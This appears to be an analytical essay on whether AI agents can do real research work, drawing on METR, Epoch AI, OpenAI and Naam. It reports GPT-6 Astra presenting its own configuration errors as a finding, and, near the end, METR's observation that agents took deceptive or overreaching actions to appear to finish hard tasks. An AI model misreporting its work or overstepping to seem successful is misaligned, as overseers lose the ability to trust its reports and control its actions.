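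A model that excels at tasks with a clear score can still be careless at tasks without one. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's main chart doesn't test either choice, because whoever writes a scoring program makes both in advance.

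### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of models on work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the points on the marking scheme. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model scored 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back any of this work if an employee had submitted it.

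The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too few tokens (the units of text that a model produces), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor would expect a junior researcher to ask whether a surprising result might be their own fault. Astra failed to do this, even though the experiment was not too long or too technical for it.

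Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, but it put so much information into a chart that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple one.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on Epoch AI's index of AI benchmarks.

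A model can score 65% on a job and still rarely produce work that meets every requirement. If it meets each of ten items in a marking scheme 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten on about 1% of attempts. At 93% per item, it would meet all ten on about half. Quality can therefore improve a great deal before people can stop checking the work, after which several tasks may become automatic in quick succession. Epoch AI has already reached this point with basic chart-making, which it now partly automates. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time.

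Freelance work shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects in areas such as architecture, animation and audio, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the models produced part of the gain. AI still fails at most of these projects, but its success rate has risen sixfold on work that only people can judge.

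### Horizons inside OpenAI

AI companies can see how agents perform on the work that their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents successfully completed at the company in the first part of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

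A second OpenAI report called *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help. Fitting METR's curve to those success rates, with the middle of each range as the length of the task, gives a rough idea of the horizons they imply:

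| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than METR's latest trend, though the horizon is far shorter than the working week estimated for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, so on these figures agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

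The 80% row is uncertain because it extends the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes from data that begin at two hours. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates would rise faster than ability if researchers learned to choose tasks that agents do well, and more slowly if they chose more ambitious tasks.

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is surprising because monitoring seems to require judgement, while code is easy to test. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter, or the code may have required knowledge of OpenAI's own systems that the agents lacked.

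### Naam's case against the extrapolations

Ramez Naam argues that data like these should replace forecasts based on benchmarks. The forecasts he criticises convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. He calculates that these implied horizons are 33 times as long as the ones the same models achieved inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long inside Google. For the best model from any company, Naam puts the implied horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

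OpenAI's published success rates support Naam's figure for the company, since they imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes in October. His Google figure comes from his reading of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. His evidence that internal horizons are growing slowly comes from OpenAI.

If OpenAI's estimates are based on an experienced employee, the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold, because METR's contractors work more slowly than such an employee. Some of OpenAI's requests may also be impossible. If 15% were, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. Neither correction would make agents reliable for a whole day's work.

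Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons greatly overstate how long a company can leave an agent alone with ordinary research work. His inference that progress is slow is less well supported, because his comparison uses the 80% horizon, which barely moved. The 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October. The 50% horizon matters more where a laboratory can easily tell which of several attempts worked. An engineer who has to read every line of an agent's code to check it may get very little from a 50% success rate.

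### Judgement or movement?

Poor judgement is now more likely than poor movement to delay the software loop. AI researchers decide every day which experiments are worth running and whether surprising results are real, but they rarely need to move objects. A lack of capable robots might delay the hardware loop for years, but poor research judgement could stall the software loop before the hardware loop mattered much.

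People can also supply judgement that AI agents lack, though less conveniently than they can do repairs. Hiring a thousand people to decide a company's research strategy wouldn't produce a decision a thousand times sooner. Each day that agents wait for a senior researcher to choose between two directions adds a day to the project, so relying on people for judgement limits the speed of the loop, as Amdahl's law describes.

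The limit may not last long. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released soon afterwards. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from inside one company, and helping with an insight is much less than choosing a research programme, but they agree with METR's grades for evaluation design.

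### Is judgement hard for the same reason as walking?

Erdil's evolutionary argument implies that AI should overtake people early in research judgement, because science is only a few centuries old and researchers differ enormously in how well they choose problems. A lack of feedback more easily explains why AI is slow to develop this skill. It can take a year to find out whether a research direction was good, and even then nobody knows what would have happened if the laboratory had chosen another.

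The evolutionary argument better explains some of the mistakes that models make. Fable 5.1's chart was crowded because the model failed to anticipate what a reader would see. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists stealth, modelling adversaries and strategic judgement among the things at which agents were significantly weaker. Animals have hidden from one another and guessed at one another's intentions for a very long time, and nearly every adult human can do both passably. If research judgement depends on old social skills and common sense, evolution may be part of the reason AI lacks it.

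Even so, machines have learned to mislead opponents when their results were scored. Poker programs learned to bluff by playing against copies of themselves, and by 2019 they were beating professionals. Computer use and simulated walking are similar cases, in which AI quickly learned an old skill once practice was easy to provide. The only comparable case that may show AI failing for long at an old skill despite plentiful, accurate feedback is the visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam*. Those errors are a problem for the feedback explanation, though the best models made few of them.

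OpenAI's success rates suggest that missing context is a third cause. Agents failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves OpenAI's models. Evolution doesn't explain this, because the skill is new, and neither does difficulty of testing, because engineers can test such code automatically. Agents may fail for the same reason that METR's contractors were slow, which is that they start each task without knowing why colleagues built a system as they did. Access to the company's records and a good memory might fix that, but a better body or better judgement would not. GPT-6 Astra can already keep notes and search its earlier work when a task outgrows the amount of text it can consider at once.

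If feedback is the main problem, developers can try to supply it by having people rate a model's choices. This is slower and costs much more than running a program, and it rewards work that looks good to the rater. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. An evaluation or research plan that only looks sensible is harder to catch than a program that doesn't run, so training on people's ratings could make a model's judgement seem to improve faster than it does. Companies could instead wait to see which research plans worked and train on the outcomes. Outcomes would be more reliable than ratings, but a model would get very few of them in a year.
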